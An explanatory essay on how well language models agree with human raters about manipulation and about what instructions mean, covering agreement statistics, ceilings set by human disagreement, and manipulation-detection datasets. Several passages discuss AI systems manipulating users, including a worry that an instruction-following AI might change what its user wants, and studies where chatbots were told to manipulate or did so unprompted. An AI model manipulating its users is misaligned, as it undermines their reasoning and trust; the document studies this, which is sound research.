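# Agreement between language models and people on ambiguous cases of manipulation and instruction

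## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Language models are AI systems that learn to write by predicting large amounts of human text. To test how well a model understands an everyday concept, researchers give the model and a group of people the same short texts and the same question, such as whether a message manipulates its reader or what someone wanted when they made a request. They then check how often the answers match. A person or model that labels or scores cases in this way is called a rater. Nearly everyone agrees on easy cases, but on ambiguous cases, careful people with the same information and rules still give different answers.

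Guilt trips are a good example of an ambiguous case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has tried to persuade her with reasons and failed, so he might make her feel guilty about her plan. Noggle points out that this may not be manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral, although many people would immediately call it that. Suppose instead that Tonya intends to go away for the weekend after half promising to help a friend move house. Two sensible readers could understand this case correctly and still disagree about it. One thinks that a half promise still binds, so Tonya ought to feel some guilt and Irving has only drawn her attention to it. The other thinks Irving is exaggerating a trivial lapse to get his way.

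People disagree about requests in the same way. A manager mentions needing some rest, and an assistant cancels all of the day's appointments. Some people would say the assistant rightly took a hint, while others would say the manager was only complaining and will be furious. The words fit both readings, and the correct one depends on the intended meaning (what the manager wanted to convey), which the assistant cannot see.

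### Herd's claim

Both kinds of case bear on a proposal for making advanced AI safe. Seth Herd worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience for about two decades before turning to AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that fit with people's own. In a comment on *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a blog post about AI systems that do not resist correction, Herd wrote that "language models already have adequate understandings of following instructions and what manipulation is", and concluded that if developers build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) and use something like a language model to define its goals, "that should work".

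The remark came out of an argument about manipulation in the *Simplifying Corrigibility* discussion. Another participant worried that an AI whose goal is to do whatever its user wants seems to have an easy way to succeed: changing what the user wants. Herd answered that users always want not to be manipulated, so an AI that aimed to do what they want would also aim not to manipulate them. This answer works only if the AI's idea of manipulation is close to the user's. Herd suggested telling the AI not to manipulate and asking how it understands the word, so that both sides could settle on a definition. The other participant thought models fell well short on instruction-following, and attributed the disagreement to a higher standard for "adequate". Herd replied that the bar can be fairly low, because people can use an AI that follows instructions approximately to build one that follows them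 better.

In a separate exchange in the summer of 2024, a researcher objected to Herd that human intent is among the most complex notions there are, because it involves genetics, psychology and culture. Herd agreed that a person's "true" intent is very hard to know, especially far into the future. But by understanding manipulation, Herd had meant only understanding the concept well enough for the AGI to avoid manipulation if it "wanted" to. Whether it would want to is a separate question. To understand intent, the AGI would only have to understand what people meant by what they said, which they could clarify in conversation.

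Herd had set out the proposal, called do-what-I-mean-and-check, in May 2024 in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. The AI's central goal is to carry out the instructions of the person in charge as that person meant them, and to ask when the meaning is unclear. It does not try to work out what would be best for the user or for humanity. The system learns what people tend to mean through prediction or some other kind of learning, and engineers must then separately make it act on what it has learned. Herd compares the AI to a good employee. When first asked to prepare some reports, this employee tells the boss which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. When told to raise sales of one product, they avoid taking sales from another, because the boss might not want that. When told to create a European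 division, they bring the boss possible plans before committing the budget. Herd's counterexample is the assistant who cancels a day of appointments based on a guess, without considering how uncertain the guess is. The model therefore has to find the most likely meaning and notice when another meaning is nearly as likely.

According to Herd's post, models in 2024 understood what people meant by what they said over 90 percent of the time. Herd thought that might be adequate if the person in charge asks a lot of questions and is ready to shut the system down and rebuild it. The post does not break the figure down by kind of request, which matters because if one request in ten is ambiguous, a model could misread all the ambiguous ones and still score 90 percent. In a 2025 follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd was less confident that the approach would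 be easy and more confident that developers would try it. Herd added that even one failure in a thousand to obey instructions is intuitively far too many for safety, though a system with built-in checks might tolerate more.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that a person can weigh. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein understands coercion as the threatened or actual application of force, and is willing to extend the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Deception, on the standard definition he gives, is intentionally causing other people to hold false beliefs. A seller can deceive a buyer using only true statements. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning.

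The borders between these categories are unclear. Sunstein opens with a list of cases and asks which are manipulative. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of extra fees. A few pages later, Sunstein gives a similar case as an example of deception, an airline ticket advertised at "just $199" that really costs $299. A rater who has to pick one label for the hotel could defend either manipulation or deception. Not everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, either. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on an ordinary day, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that it would be odd to count this as manipulation.

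Philosophers disagree about what a manipulator does to the other person's reasoning, and whether Irving's guilt trip counts as manipulation depends on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the main views. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a surgeon who exploits the fact that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate, but it fits Irving's case poorly because people can usually tell when someone is trying to make them feel guilty.

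Others, including Noggle, have defined manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason for acting. On this view, Irving manipulates Tonya if she has little to feel guilty about, but not if her guilt is fitting. Proponents disagree about whether the emotion must actually be faulty or the influencer must regard it as faulty. If Irving sincerely but wrongly thinks Tonya's plan is wicked, he has manipulated her by the first standard but not by the second.

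Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent, treated manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Their example is a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset with a patient who refuses a drug. On that view, Irving plausibly manipulates Tonya if he uses guilt to make her plan uncomfortable to carry out, even if she deserves to feel guilty. Joel Rudinow and several later philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This view covers the range of examples best, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

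Raters can also agree about everything Irving did and still choose different labels, because some people hear "manipulative" as a condemnation, like "cruel". Someone who hears it that way and thinks Irving was right to stop Tonya will say that he did not manipulate her. Sunstein prefers to define the word first and pass judgement afterwards. On his approach, a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk, and might be right to do it.

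This makes Herd's idea of asking the AI for its definition a weaker safeguard than it looks. Any short definition would be one that some philosophers reject, or would depend on a word like "undermine" that is itself hard to apply. Seeing how a model sorts actual cases is a better test.

### Why raters disagree

Two people may label Irving's message differently because the text allows several readings. A rater who sees only Irving's words has to guess what Tonya promised and whether Irving believes what he is telling her, and people tend to fill such gaps from their own experience. If that is why the raters disagree, giving them the missing facts should reduce the disagreement. With requests, the speaker can often supply those facts. The manager, for example, can say whether the remark about rest was an order.

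Raters may also disagree because the codebook, the written definitions and rules that researchers give them, is vague. If it defines manipulation only as influence that undermines reasoning, a rater who thinks of trickery and a rater who thinks of pressure may disagree about Irving even when both know every fact about the weekend, so more context will not help. A more precise rule will help, but the researchers will then be measuring agreement with their own rule, which may not be what most people mean by the word.

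The least interesting explanation for a disagreement is that a rater made a mistake. A rater may skim a message, mix up who is speaking, or click the wrong box after rating many messages, and would probably change the answer on a second look. In a table of results, these errors look the same as real disagreement, but they do not make a case ambiguous, because careful raters would have agreed on it.

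The distinction matters when, for example, most people call a message manipulative and a model does not. The model may have assumed a different background to the message, used a different but reasonable definition, or judged correctly when people made mistakes because they were tired. It may also understand manipulation poorly, and only that would count against Herd's claim. The number of mismatches is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Disagreement among the people, whatever its cause, also limits how high any model can score.

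### Why agreement counts as evidence

A researcher can check a model's arithmetic without asking anyone's opinion, but there is no such check for manipulation. Sunstein asks what people are disagreeing about when they disagree about what manipulation means. Perhaps a definition should capture people's intuitions, ordinary usage, or the majority's view, which would make the question empirical (Sunstein wonders in passing whether artificial intelligence could help with it). Sunstein's own view is that defining the word is something like interpretation, in the sense used by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On any of these views, the inquiry has to start from how people apply the word. If a model sorted messages in a way no competent speaker could recognise, it would have learned some other concept, and a user who told it not to manipulate would not get what they asked for. Agreement with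 people is therefore worth examining, although the majority can be wrong, since it can apply a word carelessly and philosophers sometimes persuade people to change their first judgments.

The person who makes a request can settle what it means. The manager, for example, knows what the remark about rest meant, or can decide when the assistant asks. Outside raters are guessing, like the model, and if they all guess wrong, a model that matches them is wrong too. Their shared guess is still useful when nobody can reach the speaker. But a study that asks the speaker has stronger evidence, which studies of manipulation can't get because they have no equivalent person to ask.

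Matching people's labels is also evidence only of what a model understands, not of what motivates it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI can know what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean without being motivated by them. The essay adds that AIs learn such concepts very early in training, from human writing, and that this makes the concepts more likely to shape what the AIs want. Herd's clarification has the same gap, since an AI could understand manipulation well enough to avoid it without wanting to avoid it.

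Easy cases are not much use for that purpose, because a crude rule can pass them. A model that called every message about guilt manipulative would catch many guilt trips, and a test of blatant ones would not distinguish it from a model that could tell fair guilt from unfair. If Tonya's plan were to cover up a crime rather than to miss a house move, the crude rule would still return the same label, but Noggle is no longer sure which label is right. A model with a good grasp of the concept ought to be less sure there too. That uncertainty is hard to score, because the human raters do not give a single answer on these cases for the model to match.

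## How does human disagreement limit the agreement that can be measured?

Suppose two people label the same 100 messages as manipulative or not. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of messages they label the same way, called raw agreement, or $P_o$ (the "o" stands for "observed"). Raw agreement can be high even if neither person has read the messages, because two people who call nearly everything manipulative will usually match.

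### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, makes an allowance for these lucky matches. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement the two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "manipulative" labels but handed the labels out at random. The top of the fraction is how far the raters beat chance, and the bottom is how far they could have beaten it. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and raters who match less often than chance get a negative number.

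Suppose two raters each call 70% of the messages manipulative and give the same label to 80% of all messages. By chance, both would say "manipulative" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of messages and "not manipulative" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

If each rater instead calls 95% of the messages manipulative and they agree on 92%, raw agreement goes up, but chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. Each rater judges five out of 100 messages innocent, but they agree on only one of those five. With so little overlap, the ratings provide almost no evidence that the raters can tell a manipulative message from an innocent one.

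When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. This is called the prevalence effect, and it means that a low kappa doesn't prove the raters are bad at the task. With so few innocent messages, a couple of answers can change kappa a lot. It would have been 0.58 instead of 0.16 if the raters' two lists of innocent messages had shared three messages instead of one. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and tends to be steadier when one label is much more common. For these raters, AC1 is about 0.91. Readers therefore need the raw agreement and the share of each label as well as the coefficient, and should be wary of comparing kappas from two datasets if manipulation is common in one and rare in the other.

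With more than two raters, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa. For each message, they calculate the share of rater pairs that agree. If five raters split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree, so the message scores 0.4. They average these scores over all the messages and then correct for chance as before, using how often the whole group chose each label.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

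$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same message, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance given all the ratings in the study. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. For yes/no labels, a mismatch usually counts as 1 and a match as 0. For scores from 1 to 5, a common choice is the squared difference, so ratings of 1 and 2 give a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 give 16. Alpha also works when raters skip some messages, which is why Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend it for such cases.

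Researchers designed agreement measures such as kappa to compare people with one another. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that these measures treat raters as interchangeable and are meant to catch random errors, whereas a model's errors tend to be systematic. A model that calls every mention of guilt manipulative could have the same kappa against a second person as someone who occasionally clicks the wrong box. The model's errors are more worrying because it would repeat them every time.

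### The ceiling for yes/no labels

A kappa of 0.52 between a model and a person could be poor or about as high as possible, depending on how much people disagree about the same messages. The human ceiling is the highest score any model could reach against a given set of human labels.

For a single yes/no case, a model's agreement with a randomly chosen person can't exceed the share of people who give the more common answer. Suppose 70% of people think Irving's guilt trip is manipulative and 30% think it is not. Two people picked at random will both say yes 49% of the time and both say no 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. (The arithmetic is the same as before, but the earlier 70% was a share of messages rather than a share of people judging one message.) A model that always answers "manipulative" agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. No model can do better, because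 it has to choose one answer and no answer has more than 70% support.

The model agrees with people more often than the typical person does here because it always gives the majority answer, which requires no special knowledge of manipulation. More generally, if a share $p$ of people say yes, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while the best model agrees with a random person with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The model's figure is higher unless people are unanimous or evenly split, when the two are equal.

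Across a set of cases, a model's average agreement with individual people can be no higher than the average size of the majority. If people are unanimous on 60 messages out of 100 and split 70/30 on the other 40, two people will agree on about 83% of the messages on average, while a model that always gives the majority answer will agree with a person on 88%.

Agreement between people is not the upper limit for a model, although researchers have often assumed it is. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this assumption with two slightly unpredictable simulated raters, each of whom might label the same item differently on different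 occasions. After training on 1,000 of their labels, a simple model agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model had learned which answer was more likely for each item and always gave that answer. It could lose this advantage if the raters relied heavily on information it did not have.

Something similar happens with real raters. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and a model judge (a language model that scores text) rated 100 answers on a five-point scale. The model gave exactly the same rating as one student on 80% of the answers and as the other on 62%, but the students matched each other on only 56%. These figures show only that the model matched each student more often than the students matched each other. A study that took 56% as the limit would have wrongly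 concluded from them that the model was superhuman.

Most studies score a model against the majority vote of a few people per case, rather than against one randomly chosen person. They treat this vote, called the reference label, as the correct answer. This changes the ceiling on measured agreement again, because a small panel's majority can easily differ from the population's. If 60% of all people would call a message manipulative, a panel of five will still contain three or more people from the minority about 32% of the time. On such messages, a model that always gave the population's majority answer would match the panel's vote only about 68% of the time. Even a panel of 25 would return the minority answer about 15% of the time.

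| How people in general split | Two random people agree | Best model against one random person | Best model against a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| 80/20 | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |

Adding raters to the vote raises the highest agreement a model can reach, except when people are evenly split. On an evenly split case, any model scores 50% on average, even one that flips a coin. Such a case adds nothing to a test that compares one label with another, though how a model handles it might be very informative. On a case split 60/40, a model that gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person only ten points more often than a coin flip would. A test of ambiguous cases therefore needs many cases or many raters to tell a good model from a bad one.

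### The ceiling for scores

Some studies have people rate how manipulative each message is, say from 1 to 5, and report the correlation between the average human score and the model's score. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and runs from −1 to 1. It ignores constant differences, so a model that always scored messages one point higher than the human average would still have a correlation of 1.

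To find the ceiling, think of each rating as a true score for the message plus some noise that differs from rater to rater. The true score is the average that the message would get if everyone rated it. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the true score alone but divides the variance of the noise by $k$. The reliability of the averaged ratings, $R_k$, is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between messages:

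$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/k}$$

The best possible model would give every message its true score. The covariance between the true scores and the averaged ratings is just $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$, since the noise is unrelated to the true scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/k}} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

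The highest correlation to expect between a model's ratings and people's average ratings is the square root of the reliability of those averages. Researchers can estimate this limit from existing ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) does this for ratings of sound and video quality, using only the number of raters, how much they differ about each item, and how much the average rating varies between items.

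If a study reports the reliability of a single rating, $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.40, which is also the expected correlation between two raters. A model's correlation with one rater can then be at most √0.40, or 0.63. The average of five ratings has a reliability of 2 / 2.6 = 0.77, which raises the ceiling to 0.88. Raising the ceiling to 0.95 would take 14 raters. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) examined a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, so the yes/no ceilings above have to be calculated by counting the possible panels.

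Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, checked the square-root rule by splitting raters into two groups. If the rule is right, the square of the ceiling for one group should be close to the correlation between the two groups' averages. For one set of speech recordings, the predicted figure was 0.798 and the actual one was 0.801. (For another set, with much noisier ratings, the match was looser, at 0.258 and 0.297.)

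A ceiling makes it easier to tell a weak model from noisy ratings. Cumlin's example is a program that predicts how people will rate speech quality. Over all the recordings, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392. People's ratings were less reliable there, but the ceiling fell only to 0.701, which explains just part of the drop, so the program had also got worse. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, found a correlation of 0.262 between their system and local people's ratings of how safe streets looked, against a ceiling of 0.737. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement between people can explain almost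 none of a model judge's shortfall.

The calculation treats all disagreement as noise around a single true score. This is reasonable if raters are trying to estimate the same thing and sometimes miss, but less so if half of them think a guilt trip deserves a 1, because Tonya really is at fault, and half think it deserves a 5. By this standard, the best model would give it a 3, even though no rater thinks it deserves a 3.

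### What a typical person would score

The ceiling describes a perfect model, but researchers often want to compare a model with an ordinary person. For this they use a leave-one-rater-out calculation. They correlate each rater's scores with the average of all the other raters' scores, then average these correlations.

When raters are noisy, the leave-one-out correlation, between one rater and the average of the others, is always lower than the ceiling for a perfect model, because both sides of the comparison contain noise. With five raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.40, its expected value is the ceiling for one rater times the ceiling for an average of four, or 0.63 × 0.85 = 0.54. A model that scored 0.60 against the panel would do better than a typical member but fall far below the 0.88 that a perfect model could reach. Some papers call both figures ceilings. In *How Humans and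 LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both alongside the scores of 16 language models and explain that the leave-one-out figure represents a typical rater and the square root of reliability represents an ideal model. For descriptions of women and of non-binary people, the models' correlations were around or above the typical rater's.

The average that a rater is compared with should exclude that rater's own scores. Otherwise, part of the correlation is the rater agreeing with themselves. In the five-rater example, including each rater's own scores would raise the figure from 0.54 to 0.72, and even five people who answered at random would each correlate with the group average at about 0.45. This distortion shrinks as the number of raters grows. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (2024), which compares models with people's ratings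 of odours, uses a formula that keeps each participant in the average.

A fair comparison also has to measure the model and the person against the same target. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts was well above the typical correlation between two experts. But an average is much less noisy than a single expert's rating, so it is easier to agree with. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.40, two experts would correlate at 0.40, and a model no better than either expert would correlate with an average of 16 at about 0.60. The model's correlation with the average should instead be compared with that of an expert who did not contribute to the average. Formal tests for replacing a human rater use comparisons of this kind.

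### When a ceiling misleads

Careless raters make the ceiling too low. Suppose raters would all label a set of easy messages the same way if they were paying attention, but each clicks the wrong box one time in ten. Two raters will agree on only 82% of the messages, and the apparent ceiling will be 90%, because even a model that made no mistakes would match a rater only that often. A model that mislabelled one message in ten would also score 82%, so it would seem as good as a person and not far from the maximum. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how often raters made mistakes when labelling texts as offensive or ironic, and concluded that mistakes accounted for much of their disagreement. With only a few labels per text, though, it is hard to tell a mistake from an unusual opinion.

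Raters can also agree for the wrong reasons, which makes the ceiling high but useless. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers classifying television programmes by violence who focused so much on getting raters to agree that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rule that counted every mention of guilt as manipulation could similarly get raters to agree while grouping harmless messages with manipulative ones.

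Two panels of raters can each be consistent and still barely agree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored separately. Both panels' average scores were reliable, with ceilings of around 0.9. Yet the largest model judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model's did. The crowdworkers' scores depended on which article a summary came from but hardly at all on which system had written it. Narayanan could not establish why the panels differed. The experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, which may have raised their agreement. A ceiling measures how consistent a group of raters is, not whether they judged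 the right thing, so the choice of raters must be justified separately.

Discarding contested cases raises the ceiling. Kraus and Kroll describe this as one of the standard ways to deal with disagreement, in which researchers treat it as a sign that an item is too hard and remove the item from the test. In the earlier example of 60 unanimous messages and 40 that split people 70/30, removing the 40 would raise the ceiling from 88% to 100%. But for a concept like manipulation, the removed cases are the ones where a model's understanding is most in doubt. Removing them may also leave very few items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. The model judge did much better on replies where people agreed more.

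Measuring agreement over all cases together can hide a model's failures on easy ones, however. Elangovan and colleagues used a dataset in which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority vote and a model's, so the model seemed as good as a person. On the most divided cases, alpha was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the model. On the 58% of cases where all five people agreed, alpha was 0.83 for the model, which gave the wrong answer about 11% of the time. The comparison is a little harsh, because choosing unanimous cases guarantees the people a perfect score, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of them. Still, the overall figure hid the model's errors on cases that people found clear.

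In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model judge and people used the same codebook to decide whether a chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user disagreed with it. Kappa was 0.52 between the model and a person and 0.54 between two people, and the paper suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions and was not specific to the model. But on the responses where both people agreed, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time, rising to 85.2% when the four labels were reduced to keeping or dropping the claim. The distinctions may well have been hard for everyone, but the model also got many cases wrong that the people could settle. The best remedy is to keep all the cases and report results separately for different levels of human agreement.

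Estimating the limit on agreement depends on knowing which cases are contested, and a few raters cannot show that reliably. If a message splits the population 60/40, a panel of three people will be unanimous 28% of the time, and nearly a quarter of those unanimous panels will give the minority answer. A researcher who assumed that the population splits the same way as the panel would, on average, estimate the majority at 76% instead of 60%. This would set the limit too high, and a model that had reached the real limit would appear to have plenty of room to improve.

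Inoshita estimated the highest accuracy a classifier could reach on a large collection of online comments that people had labelled for emotion, with only about three raters per comment. With the labels grouped into seven categories, the estimate was about 74% when the raters' answers were taken at face value, and about 61% when a method corrected for the small number of raters. The classifier Inoshita tested was 61% accurate, so it was either at the limit or 13 points below it, depending on which estimate is right. The only conclusion that held under every estimation method was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

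## Do models and people agree on what is manipulation?

In several studies, people and models labeled the same texts for manipulation. The earlier studies mostly used conversations between people, while many newer ones use AI-written messages. A fair comparison requires measuring, on the same cases, both how well people agreed with one another and how well the model agreed with them. Few of the studies report both in comparable form.

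### Conversations between people

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large datasets on manipulation, contains 4,000 conversations between pairs of characters from film scripts. Three college students, from a pool of 17, judged whether each conversation contained mental manipulation, which the researchers defined as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. In one conversation that a student labelled manipulative, a character tells a frightened partner that they are beautiful, they would love being together, and there is nothing to worry about.

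The three students gave the same answer on 2,915 conversations and split two to one on the other 1,085, which means that two students agreed about 82% of the time. Most of their labels were "manipulative", so some of that agreement was luck, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.596. (A quality review had cut the set from 4,876 conversations, which may have raised both figures.)

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much worse. When the researchers asked it whether a conversation contained manipulation, it matched the majority vote 63% of the time, or 67% with three worked examples in the prompt. A program that called every conversation manipulative would have scored 70%. A fourth student from the same pool would be expected to match the vote at least 82% of the time, because a majority vote is easier to match than a single student's answer. Disagreement among people therefore does not explain GPT-4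 Turbo's low scores.

On conversations where the students were unanimous, GPT-4 missed 127 of the 399 manipulative ones and flagged 73 of the 184 innocent ones. Its kappa with the students was 0.26, or 0.37 when it was given the worked examples. Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. Smaller models were far worse. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, flagged 895 of 899 innocent conversations.

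The researchers also gave GPT-4 Turbo definitions of 11 techniques and asked which ones a manipulator had used. It caught most of the cases in which the students thought a character was playing the victim, but the students had applied this label to only 6% of the cases where GPT-4 Turbo did. It also missed about 60% of the cases that the students had labelled "persuasion or seduction", which the codebook defines as using charm, emotional appeals or logical reasoning to make someone lower their defences. Most philosophers would count logical reasoning as rational persuasion, which they contrast with manipulation, so some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements with the codebook.

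The yes/no comparison was also uneven. The students applied the researchers' rules, which they learned from tutorials and written instructions. GPT-4 Turbo was given a short question that did not define manipulation, so its answers depended on how it interpreted the word. Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, matched the majority vote 75% of the time after training on the students' labels, so the labels followed a pattern that a model could learn. However, the students reported that long sessions made them oversensitive to signs of manipulation. Some also recognised well-known films, such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, and so knew more about the characters than the text contained.

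Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on all 4,000 conversations in the dataset and on only the unanimous ones. With worked examples in the prompt, its score rose from 67% on the full set to 72% on the unanimous set. Split conversations made up 27% of the full set, which implies that GPT-4 Turbo matched the majority on only about 53% of them. Without the examples, the figure is about 57%. Either estimate could be off by about 15 points, because the two tests used different random samples. Still, GPT-4 Turbo seems to have done little better than a coin flip on the conversations that divided the students, which the score on the unanimous set alone would not show.

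Film characters do not always talk like real people, so *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants have good reason to manipulate one another. Five students labelled 220 conversations, most with several speakers, and the researchers took the majority vote. Agreement was lower than for the film dialogues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to label, but had more trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A plausible reason is that whether a denial is manipulative depends on whether the speaker did what they deny, which a transcript may not show.

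GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named the techniques in these conversations with 27% accuracy. This rose to 42% when the researchers had it first describe each person's behavior, including any mismatch between words and actions, and then infer what they were thinking. Neither percentage is directly comparable to the students' kappa of 0.429, which is corrected for chance. The improvement suggests that some of the errors came from how GPT-4o approached the task and not from a faulty idea of manipulation.

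Agreement also depends on how detailed the question is. For *CLAIM*, Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues (2025) collected 1,063 courtroom conversations, from Supreme Court arguments to television shows such as *The People's Court*. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, partly using suggestions from language models. On a sample of 100 conversations, their kappa was 0.68 for whether anyone was manipulating and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.41 for which techniques that person used.

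Models had the same trouble with detail. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, each correctly judged whether a conversation was manipulative 61% of the time. Always answering yes would have scored about 62%. A system of several Mistral models with extra training on the courtroom data reached 73%. It identified the main manipulator 61% of the time and got the techniques right in only 26% of conversations. Sheshanarayana and colleagues found that the models often attributed manipulative intent to the wrong person.

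The researchers also tried to keep only conversations on which most raters agreed. With four raters and a yes/no question, as here, this rule removes the even splits, which raises the highest score a model can reach. It would also have raised the agreement between people if the researchers drew their sample of 100 after filtering. With five raters, the rule would remove nothing, because there is always a majority, but a three-to-two vote would count as much as a unanimous one.

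All of these model scores are out of date, because the models are from 2023 and 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the human figures have not become outdated in the same way. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech* (2026) still uses the film dialogues, turning them into audio with synthetic voices to test whether tone affects how well models detect manipulation. Tone might settle some of the cases that divided the students, though a synthetic voice also adds an interpretation that isn't in the script.

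### Messages written by AI

When an AI writes the messages, researchers know what they told it to do. In *ChatbotManip*, for example, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which they told a chatbot to manipulate the user, persuade the user, or simply help. These instructions can't always replace raters' labels, because a chatbot can fail to manipulate when told to, or manipulate unprompted. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer 520 questions twice, once normally and once with instructions to manipulate in one of 13 ways. In four of the 13 categories, the two sets of answers were hard to tell apart. One of the four was implying that the user had only two options, which the model often did without being told to.

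For 130 of the questions, three people ranked three answers by how manipulative they were: the normal one, the manipulative one, and a version of the manipulative one that the researchers had made more honest by adjusting the model's internal activity. The raters agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23), but in the nine categories the researchers kept, 77% of individual rankings put the manipulative answer above the normal one. Eshuijs and colleagues say alpha was low because subtle manipulation is ambiguous and because chance agreement is high when most rankings go the same way.

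Their model judge matched the majority of people on 84% of the questions where people were not tied, but chance alone would have produced 77%. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives about 0.3. The judge therefore agreed only weakly with people, and people agreed only weakly with one another, although ranking three answers is harder than choosing between two.

A judge can also do better when it can compare a message with another version. When GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored single answers, it gave the manipulative answer a higher score than the normal one about 89% of the time, averaged over the nine categories. This rose to about 95% when it could also see a more honest version of each answer, though the smallest GPT-4.1 model got worse. The researchers' explanation is that a judge that sees only one answer cannot tell how honest it could have been. Human raters usually have the same problem,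 so some of their disagreement may be about where to draw the line rather than which of two messages is more manipulative.

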